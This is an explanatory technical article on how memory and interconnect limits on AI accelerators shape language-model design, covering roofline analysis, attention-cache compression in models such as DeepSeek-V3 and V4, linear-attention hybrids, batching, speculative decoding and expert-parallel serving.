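# How memory and interconnect limits shape AI model architecture and training methods

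## How arithmetic, memory and links limit a large model

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. How fast a model trains or answers depends on how fast these chips calculate, and also on their memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth. Memory capacity is the number of bytes an accelerator's own memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second its processor can read from or write to that memory. Link bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the accelerator can send to other accelerators.

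The arithmetic speed of processors has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Memory has also become more expensive. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor, and a gigabyte of it cost about a third more in 2025 than in 2023. Developers have therefore changed both their models and their training methods to store, read and send less data.

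### What a model stores and computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights (also called parameters), the numbers learned in training. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion operations for every token it reads or writes.

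A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part treats every token separately. Attention brings in the earlier tokens: the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares the newest query with all earlier keys, and adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so serving software keeps them in memory instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

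2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where a head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side, and the leading 2 counts keys and values. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the cache at 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. The weights take 140 GB.

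Those sizes assume 16 bits per number. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, takes two bytes, FP8 takes one and FP4 takes half a byte. A shorter format eases every limit because the numbers take up less memory, transfer faster from memory and across links, and multiply faster on recent chips, but it increases rounding error.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts (MoE). The feed-forward part of a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters. In each MoE layer, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of the engineering, estimates that training takes about 250 billion operations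 per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which uses all its parameters for every token.

That saving applies only to arithmetic. All 671 billion weights have to stay in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next token. Even at one byte each, they take up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server of eight Nvidia H100s.

### The roofline

A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two jobs sets the pace. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the rule in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of their online textbook:

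time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

If computation and data movement overlap perfectly, the time equals this bound. If they don't overlap at all, the time is the sum of the two, which is at most twice the bound. The roofline model is named after the shape of its graph, where attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, until it reaches a flat roof at the chip's peak speed.

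In the roofline model, the break-even point is peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. An H100 does at most 989 trillion BF16 operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its break-even point is about 295 operations per byte. A workload that does fewer operations per byte leaves the processor waiting for memory part of the time, and a faster processor would not speed it up.

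Where a model falls depends mainly on how many tokens it handles together. Multiplying B token vectors by a weight matrix of D rows and F columns takes 2BDF operations. In BF16 the chip moves 2DF bytes of weights, 2BD of inputs and 2BF of outputs, so the intensity is

BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

which comes to roughly B when B is much smaller than D and F. Each weight, once fetched, does work for every token in the batch, and an H100 needs about 295 tokens per fetch to stay busy. Shortening the numbers does not change this much if the arithmetic speeds up in step. If only the weights shrink to 8 bits while the arithmetic stays in BF16, the required batch halves.

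A model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. Multiplying a 4,000-token prompt by an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix performs 2,000 operations per byte, almost seven times the H100's break-even. Training resembles prefill because it also processes thousands of known tokens together. In decode, which follows prefill, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For a single user, B is 1 and the intensity is about 1 operation per byte.

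Llama 3 70B, for example, has 140 GB of weights and needs two H100s to hold them, which together read 6.7 TB/s from memory. For each token, reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. A lone user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second.

The usual remedy is to put many users in one batch so that they share each read of the weights, but memory capacity limits the batch size. With the weights loaded, the two H100s have 20 GB left, enough for the caches of about fifteen conversations of 4,000 tokens, while the break-even batch is almost 300. Adding accelerators makes room for more conversations, but each has its own cache, so a bigger batch increases both the arithmetic and the amount of cache to read. Patel and Singh conclude that attention in decode stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

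MoE models need even larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so if the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives one thirty-second of the batch. The batch must reach about 9,400 tokens before an average expert receives 295.

Prefill is therefore usually limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, but not always. In the simulations of *SPAD* (2025), memory bandwidth mattered more to prefill when prompts were very short (such as 64 tokens) or very long, and large batches pushed decode towards the arithmetic limit. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill, and that sparser models have been pushing prefill towards the memory limit too. The two phases still differ enough that operators often run them on different servers.

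### What has to cross the links

Once a model outgrows one accelerator, the same rule applies to the links between accelerators, but the break-even point is much higher. Accelerators within a server or rack exchange data over fast scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Servers exchange data through network cards over slower scale-out links, InfiniBand or Ethernet. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink and typically 50 GB/s through its network card. To avoid waiting, it has to do about 2,200 operations for every byte it sends over NVLink and almost 20,000 for every byte it sends through the network card.

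How many bytes leave depends on how developers divide the work.

Data parallelism gives each accelerator its own share of the batch and, in the basic version, a full copy of the model. The accelerators exchange nothing until training works backwards through the layers to compute the gradients, the corrections to the weights, which they then average. This traffic depends on the size of the model, not the number of tokens, and it can overlap with other computation so that it doesn't add to the training time. A full copy of a large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, especially with the extra data that training keeps for each weight. A common variant therefore stores a slice of the weights on each accelerator and fetches the rest just before use, which increases traffic by half.

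Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different accelerators. Each accelerator sends only token vectors to the next and, in training, receives their gradients back. Some accelerators sit idle, because those holding later layers must wait for output from the earlier ones.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across a group of accelerators. In every layer, the accelerators must gather the inputs before a block of matrices and combine partial results after it, and the next calculation cannot start until the data arrive.

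Expert parallelism spreads the experts of an MoE layer over many accelerators. Each such layer needs two exchanges between accelerators. Dispatch sends each token's vector to its experts, and combine brings the results back.

An example layer has token vectors of 8,000 numbers and a feed-forward part 32,000 wide, and each accelerator contributes 30,000 tokens to a training step in BF16. By the formulas in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, tensor parallelism over eight accelerators moves about 15 GB per accelerator for the feed-forward part, and attention adds roughly as much again. The textbook leaves out expert parallelism, but sending eight vectors out and eight back per token, in both the forward and the backward pass, also moves about 15 GB per layer. Data parallelism moves 2 GB per layer. Pipeline parallelism moves 1 GB per boundary between stages,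 however many layers each stage contains.

So tensor parallelism uses links most heavily, followed by expert, data and pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism moves up this order when the batch is small enough, because its 2 GB of traffic does not shrink with the number of tokens. The order is consistent with what Huawei engineers Zuo, Lin and colleagues report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). They describe data- and pipeline-parallel traffic between servers as modest, and say many operators keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a single server because of their communication demands.

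Even inside a server there may not be enough bandwidth for tensor parallelism. How To Scale Your Model derives a ceiling on the number of accelerators in a tensor-parallel group, equal to the feed-forward width divided by the link break-even. For the layer above, the H100's break-even of 2,200 operations per byte allows a group of fourteen. On Nvidia's H800, whose link is cut to 200 GB/s, the break-even rises to about 4,900 and the ceiling falls to six, fewer than the eight accelerators in the server.

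Traffic between servers can limit expert parallelism. The online technical note *expert parallelism* gives an example for DeepSeek's model in which each GPU handles about 4,080 tokens and sends eight copies of each. That makes 32,640 token vectors per layer, or 468 MB, and the GPU receives as much back. If all of this data went through a 50 GB/s network card, the two exchanges would take about 19 milliseconds, while the layer's arithmetic for the same tokens takes about 5 milliseconds at the H100's BF16 peak. DeepSeek avoided part of this traffic by limiting how many servers each token's experts can be on.

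### The accelerators compared

The table uses peak speeds for dense matrices and one-way link bandwidths, which can be lower than the figures makers list. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, but that number assumes sparsity, a fixed pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the work. The peak for dense matrices is half that, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that H100s reach only 80–85% of the dense peak in practice. Nvidia also adds both directions when it states link speeds, so the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth is 450 GB/s one-way.

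| Accelerator | Peak BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Peak FP8 (TFLOP/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | BF16 break-even (operations per byte) | Scale-up (GB/s) | Scale-out (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 450 | 50 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 200 | 50 |
| H20 | 148† | 296† | 96† | 4.0† | 37 | 450† | 50 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141† | 4.8† | 206 | 450 | 50 |
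| GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 | 8.0 | 313 | 900 | 50 |
| Ascend 910 (2024) | 750† | none; INT8 1,500 | 128† | 3.2† | 234 | 392† | 50† |

† A commonly reported figure, not one quoted from a maker's document.

Nvidia made the H800 to fit US export rules. Zhao and colleagues give its two-way NVLink speed as 400 GB/s, down from 900 on the H100. They describe the chips as similar apart from this and the H800's slower 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use, so the table repeats the H100's peaks and memory bandwidth for the H800. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory.

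The GB200 figures are Nvidia's rack totals divided by 72, with the arithmetic figure also halved because Nvidia's total assumes sparsity. The bigger change is that NVLink joins 72 accelerators, compared with eight in an H100 server. Scale-out speed depends on the network card an operator buys, and the Nvidia rows assume one 400-gigabit card per accelerator. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives the same ratio for the related B200, whose links between racks have one-eighteenth the bandwidth of its NVLink.

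Huawei's Ascend 910 has no FP8 hardware and uses 8-bit integers (INT8) instead. Zuo and colleagues report a prefill throughput of 6,688 tokens a second per chip, or 4.45 tokens a second per TFLOP/s, which implies a peak of about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations a second.

The H800 has all of the H100's arithmetic but less than half of its scale-up bandwidth. The H20 has the H100's links and more memory, but less than a sixth of its arithmetic, and a break-even of only 37 operations per byte. By the roofline, an H20 should decode about a fifth faster than an H100 when serving a few users, but take six to seven times as long to process a long prompt.

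## Shrinking the attention cache, from Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-V4

Every token adds keys and values to the KV cache, and the processor reads the whole cache for each new token. A longer conversation therefore takes more memory and decodes more slowly.

The size of the cache per token is

layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

| Model | Layers | Numbers stored per layer | Cache per token in BF16 | Cache at 128K tokens |
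|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 2 × 8 heads × 128 = 2,048 | 516 KB | 67.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 2 × 8 heads × 128 = 2,048 | 328 KB | 42.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 512 + 64 = 576 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

The sizes per token match the ones Zhao and colleagues list for the three models. In the last column, 128K means 131,072 tokens. The cache for one conversation of that length with Llama 3.1 405B would nearly fill an H100's 80 GB of memory, even without the model's weights. At the H100's memory bandwidth, reading that cache takes about 20 milliseconds for every new token, compared with less than 3 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3's cache.

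### Sharing keys and values between heads

In multi-head attention, the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads. If each stored its own keys and values, the cache would take 8.3 MB per token, or more than a terabyte at 128K tokens.

In 2019 Noam Shazeer of Google proposed multi-query attention, in which the heads have separate queries but share one key and value. This divides the cache by the number of heads. In 2023 Google researchers proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise that splits the heads into groups and stores one key and one value per group. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 both use eight groups.

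Sharing also increases the work the processor does per byte read. In multi-head attention, each cached number takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A BF16 number takes two bytes, so this is one operation per byte. In Llama 3.1 405B, 16 heads use each number, so attention does 16 operations per byte, still far below the H100's break-even of 295.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) concludes that neither method matches the quality of multi-head attention, and *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes the loss to the parameters that sharing removes.

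### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. The method keeps different keys and values for every head but stores them in compressed form. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer multiplies the token's vector of about 7,000 numbers by a matrix that reduces it to 512 numbers, called the latent, and caches only the latent. Further matrices, trained together with the rest of the model, can expand the latent into keys and values for all 128 heads.

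Models mark the order of tokens by rotating each key through an angle that depends on its position, but rotating the expanded keys would prevent a shortcut that latent attention needs. DeepSeek therefore computes a separate key of 64 numbers to carry the position, and all heads share it. This key and the latent together take up 576 numbers per layer. Multi-head attention with 128 heads would store 32,768, or 57 times as many.

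The shortcut avoids expanding every latent again for each new token. If U is the matrix that turns a latent c into a head's key, then comparing a query q with that key gives

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

So the model can transform the new query once and compare it directly with the stored latents. For the values, it adds up the latents first and expands only the sum. For each earlier token, a head then works through 576 numbers for the key and 512 for the value, instead of 192 and 128, which is 3.4 times as much arithmetic.

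During decode, though, the processor has spare arithmetic capacity. All 128 heads use the same 1,152 bytes, so attention does about 242 operations per byte, close to the H100's break-even point. On an H20, which breaks even at 37, arithmetic speed would limit the same attention computation instead.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), quality stays comparable to that of multi-head attention. Other developers have adopted the method. For example, *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes the same 576-number entry in Kimi-VL, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

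### Reading less without storing less

Grouped-query and latent attention shrink the cache, so the processor also has less to read. Sparse attention doesn't change the cache's size, but the processor reads only part of it.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to its V3 line in 2025 and described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small extra network, the indexer, stores one short key k for every token. When a new token arrives, the indexer makes several short queries q₁, q₂ and so on, each with a weight w, and gives every earlier token the score

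Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

The main attention then reads the latents of the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.

At 128K tokens, that is one latent in 64. Memory reads fall by much less, because the indexer still reads a key for every earlier token. With 128 numbers per indexer key and 576 per cache entry, at one byte each, the model reads about a quarter of what full attention would. The indexer's arithmetic also grows with the square of the text length, but it needs far less compute than the attention it replaces because it has few heads and works in FP8.

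DeepSeek converted an existing model instead of training a new one. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the scores of full attention. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The company found no substantial loss of performance on short or long texts. In outside testing, the converted model scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, a long-context test.

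The Chinese company MiniMax uses a coarser selection on top of grouped-query attention. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the text into blocks of 128 tokens, and each group of heads picks 16 blocks to attend to. They trained a 109-billion-parameter model this way on 3 trillion tokens and found that it performed on par with one using ordinary grouped-query attention. At one million tokens, attention needed 28.4 times less arithmetic. On H800s, prefill ran 14.2 times faster and decode 7.6 times faster.

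Both methods keep the full cache in memory because a later token may attend to any part of it, so neither frees space for more conversations. The indexer keys take up a little more memory.

### The two compressed attentions of DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, stores fewer entries in its attention cache than there are tokens (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Two kinds of layers alternate through most of the model.

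Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry. The layer computes a vector and a set of weights for each token, then takes a weighted sum of the vectors. Each sum covers 8 tokens, the current 4 and the 4 before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. A context of one million tokens produces 250,000 merged entries. An indexer scores them, and the layer reads only the top 1,024 in the larger model, V4-Pro, or the top 512 in the smaller V4-Flash.

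Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries in a one-million-token context, few enough for the layer to read them all without an indexer.

A new token cannot use the entry for its own block because that block isn't complete yet, and recent tokens usually matter most. So both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, in a sliding window that doesn't grow with the text.

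Each entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value for all heads. DeepSeek stores the 64 numbers that carry position in BF16 and the other 448 in FP8, so an entry takes 576 bytes. Storing numbers in a shorter format, called quantisation, nearly halves the cache here.

DeepSeek reports that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its arithmetic per token, counted in FP8-equivalent operations. This is despite V4-Pro having more active parameters, 49 billion compared with 37 billion. V4-Flash needs 7% of V3.2's cache and 10% of its arithmetic.

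The published settings explain most of the cache reduction. V3.2 stores 61 entries per token, one in each layer. V4-Pro has 30 layers that store one entry per 4 tokens and 31 that store one per 128, so it stores

30 ÷ 4 + 31 ÷ 128 ≈ 7.7

entries per token. Lower precision accounts for most of the rest. With the indexer keys, the cache comes to about 5 KB per token, or 5 GB at one million tokens. Grouped-query attention with eight groups and the same number of layers would take 250 GB, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure of about 2%.

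Nearly all of the remaining cache is in the lightly compressed layers. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) breaks down V4-Flash's cache for 32 conversations of 64K tokens, stored in BF16. The 21 layers that merge tokens in groups of 4 hold 14.1 GB, the 20 that merge them in groups of 128 hold 0.34 GB, and the sliding windows hold 0.18 GB.

The effect of compression on quality is harder to determine. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro on finding specific items in long texts, and performance was stable up to 128K tokens and then declined. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives an accuracy above 0.82 up to 256K tokens and 0.59 at one million. V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, but not Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models with ordinary attention also struggle with long texts, so compression may not be the cause of the decline. Comparing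 V4 with V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of compression either, because the two models also differ in size, training data and optimiser.

### Sharing one cache across layers

In September 2026 DeepSeek released a model with an even smaller cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token, which is a quarter of V4-Flash's cache and 1/437 of the cache in DeepSeek's first model. One million tokens take 0.89 GB, not counting the sliding windows.

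Most of the new saving comes from layers that use another layer's cache. The model has 40 layers, and the first two have only a sliding window. The next 18 form three groups of six. In each group, the first layer stores one entry per 2 tokens, and the other five reuse its cache. The last 20 layers share a single cache with one entry per token. Together, the three group caches and the shared cache hold 3 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. The model merges far fewer tokens per entry than V4 does, but only four of its layers store a cache that grows with the text.

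The entries are also smaller because DeepSeek stores them in FP4. Each group of 16 numbers needs one extra byte to set its scale, so 512 numbers take 288 bytes. The indexer key adds 68 bytes, bringing the total to 356, and 2.5 × 356 gives the reported 890 bytes.

Rounding to 4 bits could easily damage a model, so DeepSeek applied the rounding during the last phase of training to let the model adjust, and reports only a marginal loss. It left the sliding windows in FP8 because they proved more sensitive. The new model outperforms V4-Flash overall, which shows that a strong model can work with so small a cache. But it also has almost twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so we can't tell from its scores how much the small cache reduces quality.

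Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads, while sharing across layers reduces how much it stores. Each layer still has to read the entries it uses. DeepSeek saves some of that reading by letting most layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection, so those layers don't need their own indexers.

### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention goes further and drops the growing cache altogether. Each head keeps a table of numbers, the state S, and updates it for every token:

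new S = old S + v kᵀ

where k and v are the token's key and value. To look something up, the head multiplies S by its query. With keys and values of 128 numbers, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in multi-head attention. It stays that size after a million tokens.

All tokens share the same table, so the model can no longer look up any one of them exactly. Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention manage the space better. They first retrieve what the table already holds for a key, then write only the difference from the new value. Both also fade old content, Gated DeltaNet at one rate for a head's whole table and Kimi Delta Attention at a separate rate for each row.

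*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching to Kimi Delta Attention raised scores by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Developers of large models usually combine linear layers with some full-attention layers to keep exact lookup possible. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) points out that only the full-attention layers then add to the cache. Using three linear layers for each full-attention layer shrinks the cache to about a quarter of its original size.

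Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next both use this ratio. Moonshot trained Kimi Linear and a version with latent attention in every layer on the same recipe. Kimi Linear scored higher and decoded up to six times faster at one million tokens. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the model still needs its full-attention layers to carry information across the whole text. Moonshot has since scaled up the design. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a system with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 linear layers and 24 layers with latent attention. Short texts benefit less, because linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens, according to work cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026).

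MiniMax first mixed linear and ordinary attention, then switched to grouped-query attention in every layer, and then adopted sparse attention in MiniMax-M3 (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). M3 has 57 sparse layers and three that read the whole cache. Dropping linear attention meant storing every token again, but the sparse layers read only some of them.

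Alibaba has kept its hybrids, so developers have not settled on one attention design. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open models as of September 2026. Five contain linear-attention layers, and one, K2-Horizon, still uses plain grouped-query attention throughout. All eleven keep some layers that can look up individual tokens or compressed groups of them.

### Methods from developers without chip restrictions

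Many of these methods did not originate with companies short of chips.

| Method | Cache stored | Cache read per new token | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query and grouped-query attention | Smaller | Smaller | Google, 2019 and 2023 |
| Latent attention | Smaller | Smaller | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Sparse attention with an indexer | Slightly larger | Smaller | DeepSeek, 2025; MiniMax, 2026 |
| Compressed attention of DeepSeek-V4 | Smaller | Smaller | DeepSeek, 2026 |
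| Sharing across layers | Smaller | Smaller only if layers also share selections | MIT; Microsoft and Tsinghua University, 2024 |
| Linear attention | Fixed size | Fixed size | Swiss and US researchers, 2020 |

Multi-query attention came three years before the first US controls on AI chips. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba adopted, and Nvidia has also built its own hybrids. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits the Microsoft and Tsinghua work with inspiring its method of building later layers' caches from an earlier layer's output. DeepSeek's 4-bit cache format follows one of Nvidia's.

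The methods that DeepSeek itself originated address a memory shortage that US developers also faced. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effort to save memory to a general trend in which models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50%. The H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 have less link bandwidth than H100s but no less memory. A smaller cache helps with the lower bandwidth only where servers have to send caches to one another.

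## Serving DeepSeek-V3 when memory reads set the speed

For a single user, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) can decode no faster than its accelerators can read those weights:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights

Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB in FP8 and fits in a server of eight H100s, which together read memory at 26.8 TB/s. Reading the weights once takes 15 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 66 tokens per second.

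Faster arithmetic does not raise this limit. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), the best single-user decoding speed on an Nvidia B300 server was only 1.42 times that on an H20 server, although the B300 server has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. To generate more tokens per second with the same memory bandwidth, operators have to produce more tokens per read or make each read smaller.

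### Batching, paged caches and shorter weights

Batching shares one read of the weights among many users. *RoofLang* (2026), which models serving systems, expresses the memory traffic as

bytes per token = weights read ÷ batch size + cache of one conversation

In a dense model, a batch of 32 cuts the weight reads per token by a factor of 32. An MoE model gains much less at first, because different tokens go to different experts. If DeepSeek-V3's router, which picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, spreads tokens evenly and independently, then in each layer a batch of B tokens uses on average

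256 × (1 − (31/32)^B)

experts.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read per layer | Experts read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 57 | 7.2 |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 |
| 128 | 252 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 256 | 0.5 |

With 32 users, expert reads per token fall by only about a third. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the same effect, with V3's reads climbing from 37 billion parameters towards all 671 billion as the batch grows. Once the batch exceeds about 128 tokens, the accelerators read nearly every expert, so further users add almost no weight reads.

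A larger batch also slows each user down. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) measured 89 tokens per second for a single request on four AMD MI250 accelerators. With 64 requests, the total rose to 1,327 tokens per second, but each user got 21. SemiAnalysis reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* that throughput per accelerator on Nvidia's Blackwell chips falls 22-fold when the target speed per user rises from 100 to 200 tokens per second.

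Cache memory limits how large a batch can get. Early serving software reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per conversation, long enough for the longest possible answer, and much of that memory stayed empty. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced PagedAttention, which divides cache memory into small blocks and gives a conversation a new block only when its last one is full. A table records which blocks belong to which conversation, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory, and conversations with the same opening can share the blocks that hold it. Each conversation's cache is as big as before, but less memory sits empty, so more conversations fit in a batch and share each read of the weights.

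DeepSeek-V4's layers store different kinds of entries at different rates, which did not suit PagedAttention. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two separate stores instead. One gives each conversation a fixed-size block for its sliding windows and for tokens still waiting to be merged. The other holds the compressed entries in paged blocks. Each paged block covers a multiple of 128 tokens, so it fits both layers that merge 4 tokens and layers that merge 128.

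Storing weights in fewer bits makes each read smaller and leaves more memory for caches. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that changing the weights from FP8 to FP4, and attention from BF16 to FP8, raised throughput by up to 1.8–1.9 times with negligible loss of accuracy. Chips without 4-bit arithmetic can benefit too. On H20s, for example, LMSYS stored V4-Pro's experts in FP4 and calculated in FP8, which made room for 1.7 to 4.5 times as many cached tokens, depending on how the model was laid out across the servers.

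### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several tokens per read even for a single user. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens. The full model then processes all of them in one pass, like a short prompt, and computes its own probabilities at each position.

Suppose the full model gives a token x the probability p(x), and the draft model gave it q(x). The software accepts a drafted x with probability

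min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))

It discards the first rejected token and all the drafted tokens after it, then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts every drafted token, the same pass also provides one extra token.

This rule, which Google researchers published in 2022, leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. A token x can appear in two ways:

- The draft model proposes x and the software accepts it. The probability is q(x) × min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)).
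- The software rejects the proposal and draws x as the replacement. Rejection has probability 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q). The replacement probabilities are divided by this same sum, so it cancels and leaves max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

The two add up to p(x). For example, suppose the full model gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, while the draft model gives them 70% and 30%. The software accepts five in seven proposals of "cat", so "cat" is the output 50% of the time. It accepts every "dog" and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog", so "dog" is the output 30% + 20% = 50% of the time. A poor draft model slows decoding but doesn't change the output probabilities.

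DeepSeek-V3 has its own draft module, a single extra layer that predicts one token further ahead, a method DeepSeek calls multi-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues report that the full model accepts 80–90% of these predictions, which gives 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass, and that generation runs 1.8 times as fast. Operators now draft further ahead. One setup for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* drafts six tokens at a time.

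Checking drafted tokens uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the processor waits for memory, but a large batch leaves little capacity idle. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that multi-token prediction raised V4-Pro's throughput several-fold on AMD chips at the same speed per user, but tended to reduce throughput at the largest batches.

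### Separate machines and widely spread experts

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate machines. If they shared machines, every long prompt would interrupt the answers in progress, and both phases would have to use the same batch sizes and layout. The prefill machines send each finished cache to the decode machines, so compressing the cache also reduces traffic between them. Only the decode machines have to keep each cache until its answer is finished, so LMSYS served V4-Pro with 96 GB H20s for prefill and 141 GB H20s for decode.

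DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 32 accelerators in prefill and 144 in decode, according to the company's 2025 overview, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Based on V3's published dimensions, each routed expert takes about 2.6 GB in FP8 across all layers. If eight accelerators split the 256 routed experts, each would need 82 GB for its 32, more than an H800 can hold. With 144 accelerators, each holds two routed experts and the shared one, which together take less than 8 GB, so most of the remaining memory can go to caches.

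A wide group also pools more tokens for each expert. Over one day in February 2025, an H800 server produced an average of 14,800 output tokens per second, and each user received 20 to 22 per second. That works out to about 700 simultaneous conversations per server, or 12,700 in a group of 18 servers. An average expert receives about 400 tokens per step from the whole group, compared with 22 from a single server. According to the roofline model, 400 tokens are enough to keep the processor busy, although DeepSeek processes each batch in two halves, so an expert receives only about 200 at a time.

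Other teams have reproduced the design. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s with 2,000-token prompts. DeepSeek's lower figure is an average over a day of real traffic. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) extends the design by putting attention and experts on separate GPUs. Several copies of the attention part can then feed the same experts, which gives each expert a larger batch.

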